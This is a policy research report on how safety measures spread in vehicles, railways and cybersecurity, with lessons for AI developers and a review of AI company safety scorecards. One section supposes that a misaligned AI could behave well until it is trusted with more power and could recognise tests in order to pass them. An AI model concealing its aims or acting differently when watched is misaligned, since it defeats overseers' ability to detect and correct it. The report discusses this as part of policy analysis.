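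NHTSA issued its rule in April 2007, requiring electronic stability control on 55% of model-year 2009 vehicles and all model-year 2012 vehicles. Carmakers moved faster than the rule required, and more than 80% of new light trucks had the device in 2009. Inexpensive cars and most pickups were among the last to get it, so the rule probably mattered most for people who bought those vehicles.

The early, voluntary installations of electronic stability control also gave the regulator its evidence. NHTSA compared crashes in the last model years without the device and the first with it, using crashes in which the driver wasn't at fault as a control. Fatal rollovers fell by 60% in cars and 74% in light trucks. Kahane estimates that the device saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. If the benefit grows in proportion, universal use would save about 6,500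 a year. Roughly six in ten new vehicles still lacked it in 2007, so waiting another year for universal adoption meant something like 4,000 more deaths. This estimate is probably a little high, because people drive newer vehicles more.

### Couplers and air brakes

Brakemen on nineteenth-century American freight trains walked along the roofs of moving cars to work the brakes by hand. Workers had to stand between two cars to join them with the old link-and-pin coupler. They faced most of the danger from equipment that the railways chose.

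George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869. By 1880 railways had put his automatic version on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. Railways equipped passenger trains long before freight trains. In 1889, fewer than 12% of all cars and locomotives had train brakes, according to *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, an old railway text on the website Chest of Books.

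Besides a lack of concern for workers, a coordination problem slowed the adoption of safety devices on freight trains. Freight cars passed constantly between companies' trains, so a railway that put air brakes on its own cars got little benefit when it ran them among cars without any. Couplers also had to match. Most railways equipped their freight trains only after the industry had found ways to make technical changes together, and its association of car builders didn't settle on a standard type of automatic coupler until the late 1880s. Some companies then moved quickly. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80% of its freight cars, according to a note to Stanford University's *Chapter 7*.

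In 1893 the U.S. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes from January 1898. According to *Milestones Safety*, a history by the Federal Railroad Administration, the government then postponed the deadline to 1900 because railways in a depression couldn't afford to take unequipped cars out of service. A second act in 1903 required power brakes on at least half the cars in a train, and regulators later raised the minimum to 75%. By about 1910, more than 98% of cars and locomotives had train brakes.

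Nobody can say how much of that rise the law caused. Railways had a commercial reason to buy air brakes, since heavy or fast trains were unsafe without them. In this report's terms, the brakes had a low or even negative tax once enough cars had them. The law could still have helped by giving each railway reason to expect that the others would equip their cars too.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically stops a train that is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. The US National Transportation Safety Board began asking for something like it after a 1969 collision in Connecticut, but most railways didn't install such a system for almost 40 years. The board later counted more than 150 accidents that one could have prevented, which killed about 300 people in total.

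In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress required positive train control, which automatically slows or stops trains to prevent such crashes, on main lines carrying passengers or the most poisonous cargoes by the end of 2015. As the deadline approached, railways warned that they would have to suspend services, and Congress extended it to 2018, or to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. In December 2017 three people died at DuPont, Washington, when a passenger train took a curve far too fast on a line where the system wasn't yet working. The railways finished installing it in December 2020.

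Railways had almost no commercial reason to buy positive train control, which makes it the best transport example of a safety device that companies wouldn't use without a mandate. But the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. A company's failure to adopt a device therefore doesn't prove that adopting it would have made society better off.

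### The emergency-braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all the new cars in the United States promised to make it standard by the production year ending in August 2023. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, negotiated the commitment. NHTSA estimated that this would make the braking standard three years sooner than a formal rule would. The estimate was plausible given how slowly NHTSA makes rules. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by 2022 the agency had completed only six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all of them late.

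The carmakers kept their promise, but at very different speeds. In the 2017 model year, NHTSA found that only four of the 20 had made automatic emergency braking standard on more than half of their vehicles. Three years later, ten had passed the 95% target, but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Some of the slowest then caught up quickly. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in one year. General Motors went from 73% to 98% the year after. By December 2023, all 20 had met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

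This is strong evidence against the claim that safety devices spread only after mandates. No law required the system on any of those vehicles, and IIHS expected the commitment to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. But the carmakers were under some pressure. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* rewarded the technology in their ratings, and regulators published each company's progress. Congress also ordered a federal standard in November 2021, before the last companies caught up, but carmakers plan their models years ahead, so the order may have had little effect on them.

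The pledge's standard was far below what the technology could do. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph removes 64% of a car's kinetic energy, which is useful in city traffic, but losing 10 mph at 62 mph removes only 30%. Carmakers also had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to include their heavier pickups and vans in the 95% target. In 2023, General Motors had fitted the system to 6% of these vehicles.

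NHTSA's standard, issued in May 2024, is far more demanding. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a vehicle must avoid hitting a car ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It must also apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. The standard also covers heavier pickups and vans. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

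The carmakers' trade association called the decision to keep the standard largely unchanged "disastrous" and went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light, and that the technology had progressed less than expected. It also asked for evidence on the danger of cars braking when they shouldn't. Despite the announcement's title, the extension is still a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it.

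Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule's original deadline gave carmakers more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The 90% figure is weak evidence that the delay is unnecessary, since a system can satisfy the pledge and still fall well short of the standard. NHTSA estimates that a two-year delay would lead to about 720 additional deaths, less any that carmakers prevent by meeting the standard early.

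### Do devices spread only after mandates?

Kahane's study gives dates for many other devices. For light trucks, the table compares the model year by which about half of new vehicles had each device with the year a federal rule for it took effect or began to phase in.

| Device | Half of new light trucks | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | 1964 | 1971 |
| Brakes with a backup hydraulic circuit | 1966 | 1983 |
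| Stronger door locks | 1967 | 1972 |
| Front disc brakes | 1971 | 1983 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 1976 | 1981 |
| Front lap-and-shoulder belts | 1976 | 1976 |
| Windscreens bonded to the frame | 1979 | 1978 |
| Side door beams | 1994 | 1993 |
| Frontal airbags | 1995 | 1995 |
| Electronic stability control | 2008 | 2009 |

The early dates overstate how voluntary the changes were, because rules for passenger cars often came first, and a company that has to put stronger door locks in its cars may as well use them in its trucks. Still, carmakers have also adopted some safety improvements that no federal rule required. By 2002, 55% of new light trucks had devices that tighten a seat belt in a crash or limit its force on the chest. Carmakers also softened the lower parts of their dashboards. NHTSA twice proposed to regulate these but never did, though Kahane thinks the proposals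 may have influenced carmakers anyway.

Beams, bonded windscreens and airbags spread at almost the same time as rules began to require them. Mandates seem to matter most for devices that customers won't pay for, and for the companies and cheaper models that a device would otherwise reach last.

Rules can also raise the quality of safety devices. Some early tyre-pressure monitors detected a soft tyre because it turned faster than the others, so they missed the problem if all four were equally soft. More than 30% of new vehicles had some kind of monitor in 2005, before the rule requiring them applied, but the simpler systems wouldn't have met that rule. The 30% figure therefore overstates how many vehicles had a good monitor.

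### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. Peltzman estimated that the early federal rules had saved no lives overall, because the drivers they protected had more accidents and killed more pedestrians. If AI developers behave the same way, a better safety technique may lead them to release riskier systems. In Gan's model, racing developers respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels about a third, or slightly less, of the benefit.

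Some evidence supports Peltzman's view. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers of cabs with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of cabs without them, and had about as many accidents. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among the drivers they studied, and suggested that people had used the added safety to make faster trips.

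Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on seat belt use across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant support for the idea that belts make people drive carelessly.

The stability control results are also evidence that riskier driving did not cancel all of the device's benefit, because they come from real crashes and so include any change in how people drove. If drivers had used the device to go faster, they might have hit more pedestrians or caused more crashes with other vehicles. Kahane found no significant change in fatal pedestrian collisions, and a 16% drop in fatal collisions with other vehicles in which the driver of the equipped vehicle was at fault.

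Kahane's long-term figures are harder to interpret. Between 1983 and 2012, vehicle technology and belt use roughly halved an occupant's risk of death. All other factors combined, including roads, medicine and driving habits, reduced it by only about 16%, even though drunk driving had become much less common. Riskier driving might partly explain why that reduction was so small, but Kahane points to changes in the population and in where people drive. Together, the studies suggest that riskier driving cancels some of the benefit of some devices, most plausibly those whose effects drivers can feel, such as better brakes.

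### How far the comparison with AI holds

Car buyers have a reason to pay for safety because they will usually be in the car if it crashes, whereas buyers of access to an AI model have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a catastrophe. Evidence from transport as a whole is therefore likely to overstate how much developers will do voluntarily. Devices that protect other people are a closer comparison, such as the reflective tape that makes a truck's trailer visible to drivers at night. NHTSA required the tape on new trailers from December 1993, and a later rule extended the requirement to older ones. In 2012 the tape saved an estimated 161 people, all of them in other vehicles.

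Pedestrian detection is a more hopeful case. The 2016 pledge didn't cover it, as IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* notes, but most new cars had it by 2023. The same system that protects a car's owner can also detect pedestrians, and the ratings rewarded carmakers for including pedestrian detection. AI developers are more likely to adopt a technique that prevents catastrophes if it also fixes faults that customers notice.

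Road safety also has much better data than AI safety. NHTSA could measure how stability control affected rollovers because cars from the last model years without it had 353 fatal rollovers, and cars from the first model years with it had 98. AI developers can't make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. A carmaker can also buy a proven part from a supplier and fit it to millions of identical vehicles, and stability control reused much of the hardware of antilock brakes. By contrast, Charbel found that safety teams at different AI companies were each rebuilding the same filters, and a technique that works on one model may not work on the next.

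The emergency-braking pledge had a numerical target, a deadline, a defined test and annual figures for each company, and outsiders can judge an AI company's pledge by whether it has the same features. Fulfilling the braking pledge still took seven years, and the stricter federal standard may not apply until ten years after Congress ordered it. AI developers replace their models within months, so a rule on that timetable could be obsolete before it took effect. However, once a developer adopts a safeguard, it can often add it to every copy of a model it runs. By contrast, when stability control reached all new American vehicles in the 2012 model year, about four-fifths of the vehicles on the road still didn't have it.

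## Known cybersecurity defences that went unused

Cybersecurity is probably the closest analogy to AI safety among older industries. Unlike carmakers, software companies can change their products as quickly as AI developers do, and can send a fix to all their users overnight. They also compete to be first, and much of the harm from an insecure product falls on people who never bought it. Engineers have known about many cybersecurity defences for decades. Some reached almost everyone without a general law requiring them, while adoption of others stalled.

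### Why companies leave known defences unused

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

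The incentive to use a defence is weaker still when the victim is a stranger. Attackers often take over thousands of badly protected computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it against Amazon. The US Council of Economic Advisers later made the same point about businesses in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

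Buyers also have trouble telling good security from bad. Suppose half of the products on sale are secure and worth $3,000, the other half are insecure and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. At that price nobody sells a secure product, so the price falls to $1,000 and only insecure ones remain. An independent evaluation could solve this problem, but Anderson found that sellers who choose and pay their own evaluator look for the most lenient one.

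Software companies gain a large advantage by releasing early, because people want the program that others already use and find it hard to switch later. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for a company to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also have made work harder for the outside programmers a new platform needed to attract.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on security if it counts only its own losses. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company should stop well before it has removed the danger. Under two broad sets of assumptions, the best amount is never more than 37% of the loss the company would otherwise expect. (Other researchers have since constructed cases that break this limit.)

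An invented example shows what happens when outsiders suffer too. A company expects to lose $10 million from attacks, and outsiders expect to lose $30 million. Spending $2.5 million would halve both losses, and spending $7.5 million would cut them to a quarter. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Spending | Company's loss | Outsiders' loss | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
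| **0** | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **2.5** | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| **7.5** | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

If each further dollar achieves less in the same smooth way, the company does best by spending $2.5 million, while everyone as a whole does best if it spends $7.5 million. But a company that spent $7.5 million would be no better off than if it had spent nothing.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to neglect its most vulnerable information if protecting it would cost too much. Their model excludes catastrophic losses, so the 37% limit does not apply to how much an AI developer should spend to prevent a catastrophe.

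### Defences that need other users

Some defences do little for the first people who adopt them. Suppose a secure protocol costs each user $20 and is worth $1 to that user for every 1% of people who have it. Each person would gain $80 if everyone adopted it, but nobody gains by adopting it until more than 20% of people have it. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled this problem and found it especially bad for tools that prove who sent a message. If Bob gets an unsigned email that appears to be from Alice, it may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her emails. Bob must either accept unsigned messages, and so remain exposed to forgeries, or reject email from everyone who hasn't adopted the tool.

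A government could solve this by requiring everyone to adopt the protocol, but Ozment and Schechter pointed out that requiring it of the first fifth of adopters may be enough. Subsidies can also help, as can agreeing to adopt together or bundling the protocol with something people already want. A large organisation may even start alone, as companies did when they bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices. Those machines then gave other people a reason to buy one.

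SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection, spread in a similar way. It largely replaced telnet, which sent passwords unencrypted. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, argued that SSH succeeded mainly because it did the same job as telnet and was easier to use. Most people used it to reach their own organisation's computers, so an administrator could switch everybody over without waiting for outsiders. Most AI safety techniques don't depend on outsiders either. A company's monitor, for example, works whether or not its rivals have one. The slow adoption of defences that depend on other users is therefore weaker evidence about AI developers.

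### Encrypted web connections

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and uses a certificate to let the browser check that it has reached the right site. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, and credit card companies later required online shops to use it. But in 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and the encryption used a lot of computing power. The card companies' rule had led shops and banks to use HTTPS, but not enough other sites followed.

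By the end of 2015, Firefox users loaded about 40% of pages over HTTPS. That December, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that HTTPS requires and automating their installation. Google already ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure". The share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose to 58% in mid-2017 and 81% in early 2020, according to Let's Encrypt.

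TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026, HTTPS carried 98.6% of human web traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. The figure for China, where Cloudflare has a small presence, was 86.8%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2006 count of certificates because they measure traffic, most of which goes to a small number of popular sites. TechnologyChecker also found 283,317 domains with a faulty certificate.

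The US government ordered its own agencies to encrypt their public websites by the end of 2016, but no general law required other site owners to do so. Free certificates lowered the cost of encryption, and browser warnings put pressure on owners who hadn't encrypted their sites. Because the two changes overlapped, it is unclear from the figures how much each contributed to adoption.

### Logging in with more than a password

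Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough. Google began offering it to everyone in 2011, but seven years later one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. Twitter reported a rate of 2.3% for the second half of 2020. Yet Microsoft said in 2020 that more than 99.9% of the hacked accounts it tracked didn't have it.

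During 2021, Google turned on a second login step for more than 150 million accounts without waiting for users to choose it, and reported that break-ins to those accounts fell by half. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began requiring a second step from contributors in 2023, and about 95% of those told to add it that year did so.

Businesses adopted multi-factor login earlier than individuals did. Okta, which supplies login systems to companies, reported that 35% of its customers' users had it just before the pandemic, 64% in January 2023 and 70% in January 2025. Adoption rose partly because of remote work and partly because many insurers, after heavy losses to ransomware, refused to cover companies without multi-factor login. Law also played a part in European banking, where payment rules require a second check for many online purchases.

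Gaps in the use of a known defence can be disastrous. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a server at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US healthcare system. Its parent company had a policy of using multi-factor login on systems that outsiders could reach, but this server didn't have it. The attack disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies for weeks and exposed the data of about 190 million people. An outsider relying on the policy would have concluded that all such systems had multi-factor login.

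### Patches and warnings

In March 2017 Microsoft released an update that repaired a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked the update, hitting more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forcing English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Delays that long are normal. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that the American government had listed as already being used by attackers. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within about five days.

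Patching takes time, because an update can break other software and somebody has to test it first. Chrome and many phone apps avoid most of the delay by updating themselves. Since 2021 the US government has set deadlines for its civilian agencies to repair the flaws on its list of those attackers are known to have exploited, but these don't bind private companies.

Some operators may not know they have a problem. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. About three weeks after the flaw became public, the researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and randomly split their operators into two groups. They emailed warnings to one group immediately and to the other more than a week later. After eight days, 39.5%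 of the warned operators had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned.

An email therefore raised the rate by almost half at next to no cost, but most recipients still did nothing. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li et al., 2016) compared several kinds of message for other security problems. The best was a detailed email sent directly to operators, which led an additional 11% of them to act. Warnings would probably achieve less with frontier developers, because they employ many of the people who write the safety research and so are less likely to be held back by ignorance.

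### Internet routing

Internet networks exchange announcements about which addresses they can reach, and the basic routing protocol has no way of checking these announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally diverted YouTube's traffic from around the world to itself, and the site was unreachable for about two hours. Researchers had already proposed several secure versions of the protocol, but providers hadn't adopted any.

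A more modest system, RPKI, became available in 2011. It lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce them, so that other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. A signed record protects nobody if other networks don't check it, and a network that checks gains little if few holders have signed. This is a clear example of the problem Ozment and Schechter described, and adoption was slow. Signed records did not cover half of the routes in the older and larger part of the address system until May 2024.

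The regional bodies that hand out internet addresses made signed records free and fairly easy to create. From about 2019, AT&T and other large carriers began rejecting invalid announcements, which made signing more worthwhile for everyone else. According to a White House plan from September 2024, signed records covered about 70% of routes in Europe and 39% in North America. The American delay was partly legal, because many holders of old addresses had never signed a contract with their regional body and their lawyers disliked the terms.

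### Memory-safe programming languages

In C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers have exploited such mistakes since at least 1988, when the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

In 2019, 223 memory errors made up 76% of the security flaws in Google's Android phone software. Google moved new work to memory-safe languages such as Rust rather than rewriting the old code, because recent code contains most of the flaws and old code gets safer as people find and fix its mistakes. By 2024 there were fewer than 50 memory errors, 24% of Android's flaws, and in 2025 the share fell below 20%. No law required the switch, and its benefits seem to have made up for the effort. Google reported in 2025 that its programmers withdrew changes written in Rust only about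 a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

Memory-unsafe languages are still common elsewhere. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners examined 172 important open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. They found that 52% of the projects contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and that such code made up 55% of all the lines. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and rewriting working code takes them a lot of work for the benefit of strangers. AI developers are in a better position to copy Google's approach, since they train new models often and can use a new technique in the next one.

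### Gatekeepers

A company that many others depend on can achieve some of what a legal mandate would. Without a new law, Google could push millions of website owners towards encryption because most people used its browser, and GitHub could require programmers to use a second login step or lose access. Both companies could also check compliance automatically. A browser, for example, can detect immediately whether a site is encrypted.

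Frontier developers are gatekeepers for the businesses that build on their models, so a safe default at one developer can protect the customers of thousands of companies. It is hard to find anyone with the same power over the developers themselves. Cloud companies and chip makers come closest, since a developer can't train a model without them. But several of them invest in AI developers or compete with them, and they have no quick way to test whether a developer follows up on its monitor's alarms. Gatekeepers also act for their own reasons. Anderson pointed out that companies often use security technology to shut out competitors, as when a manufacturer makes its printers print badly with another firm's toner.

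### The switch to post-quantum encryption

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum encryption uses problems that researchers believe neither kind of computer could solve in a reasonable time. The switch is worth making before a large quantum computer exists, because spies can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

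Cloudflare turned on post-quantum protection by default in October 2022. It works only if the visitor's browser also supports it, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Use then grew rapidly, which heise's *Cloudflare Report* attributes to browser updates. By late October 2025, the protection covered most human traffic to Cloudflare's network, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). By December 2026 the share was 73%, though most of the people it protects have probably never heard of it.

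The 73% covers only part of the upgrade. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) points out that those connections still use the old kind of certificate to prove that a website is genuine. Cloudflare also makes a separate connection to the website's own server, and that connection may use a different method, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a tool that tests these servers and chooses post-quantum protection wherever they support it. Owners still have to upgrade servers that don't.

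AI then made the switch to post-quantum encryption more urgent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to take several more years to switch their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.

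The companies had told the American government first. On December 2, the National Security Agency advised operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Cloudflare moved the date for its full switch from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

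The move to quantum-resistant encryption is partly mandated. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for national security systems must use it from January 1, 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Google had set itself a target of 2029, and Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to be at least two years ahead of the government. The companies' dates are still only promises, and they have strong selfish reasons to keep them, since their own secrets and their customers' data are at risk. AI developers have had security lapses of their own, but this defence protects the company that pays for it, which isn't true of most measures against an AI catastrophe.

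The new encryption may also need replacing. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The method doesn't break them in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto reports that the government's advice therefore stressed being able to replace encryption easily, as well as choosing a strong kind. A law on AI safety that named one technique would face the same difficulty if researchers later found a flaw in that technique.

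### Attackers reveal weaknesses, but misalignment may stay hidden

Anderson used a simple calculation to show how hard it is to defend a large program. Suppose it has a million faults, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one fault. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 faults and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing.)

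Successful attacks harm their victims, but they also provide a steady supply of evidence. Defenders learn from a break-in which fault to repair, and insurers get a reason to change their terms. Ransomware attacks provided this kind of evidence for multi-factor login. Cryptographers invite attacks for the same reason, since, according to the joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

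Misalignment may not produce evidence of this kind. A thief profits from a flaw by using it, whereas a misaligned AI system might do best by behaving well until people trust it with more power. Its developer, and any customer or insurer who asked, would then see a clean record. Developers can hire people to test the system as an attacker would, but a system that recognises a test can behave well for them too. Even with real attackers, a clean record can mislead. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found had always been in the mathematics, though many skilled people had spent years looking for such weaknesses.

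The cybersecurity record is a better guide to AI misuse than to misalignment. Criminals who try to use a model for hacking will keep showing developers where its safeguards fail, much as they do with other software. For misalignment, developers may have to adopt safeguards before anything has visibly gone wrong, whereas most of the pressure on businesses to adopt multi-factor login came after attacks had done damage.

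## Scorecards and surveys of what AI developers promised and did

People who grade AI developers rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. Most of a company's safeguards run on its own computers, so outsiders can't count them the way road-safety regulators count cars with stability control or browser makers count encrypted pages.

### What a score can measure

Grades based on published documents can understate or overstate what a company does. Suppose one company uses 20 of 30 safety measures but describes only 15 of them in public, while another uses 15 and describes them all. Both score 50%. A third company that promises all 30 but uses only 10 might score higher than both if the graders accept promises as evidence.

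A company can fall short of its own policy even when it takes the policy seriously. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also run some tests without basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these methods, a model can look less dangerous than it is. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic published them. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

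### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on safety. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

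The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but 11 scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as both 17% and 22.9%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

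Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, since describing security in detail may help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without much danger.

A high score can also mean very little. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because half the companies don't make models that produce either and so passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

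The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have promised to do what they were already doing.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the index published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave them public documents, test results and news reports from before June 3, along with answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator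 should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute warns that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

The highest grade was a C+. The table compares the scores with those from a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
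| **Anthropic** | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| **Meta** | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| **xAI** | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| **Mistral** | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved, though Anthropic's gain is too small to be meaningful and the institute changed some of the indicators. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including whether a company monitors the models it uses internally. No company scored above a D+ in this area, and six of the nine failed.

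The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. All four also reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Yet they all scored higher than the year before. This may be because a company can earn credit for a fuller document even if the document promises less.

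The institute has its own position on AI risk. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement for the institute's summary. Companies can lose marks for not endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, or for not answering the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but neither helps customers or the public much in judging whether a company's safeguards work.

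Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but customers who can add safeguards can usually remove them too. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

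Another group, SaferAI, rated the risk management of 12 companies in 2025 and found all of it weak or very weak, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The institute's own ratings aren't fully independent of SaferAI's, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks.

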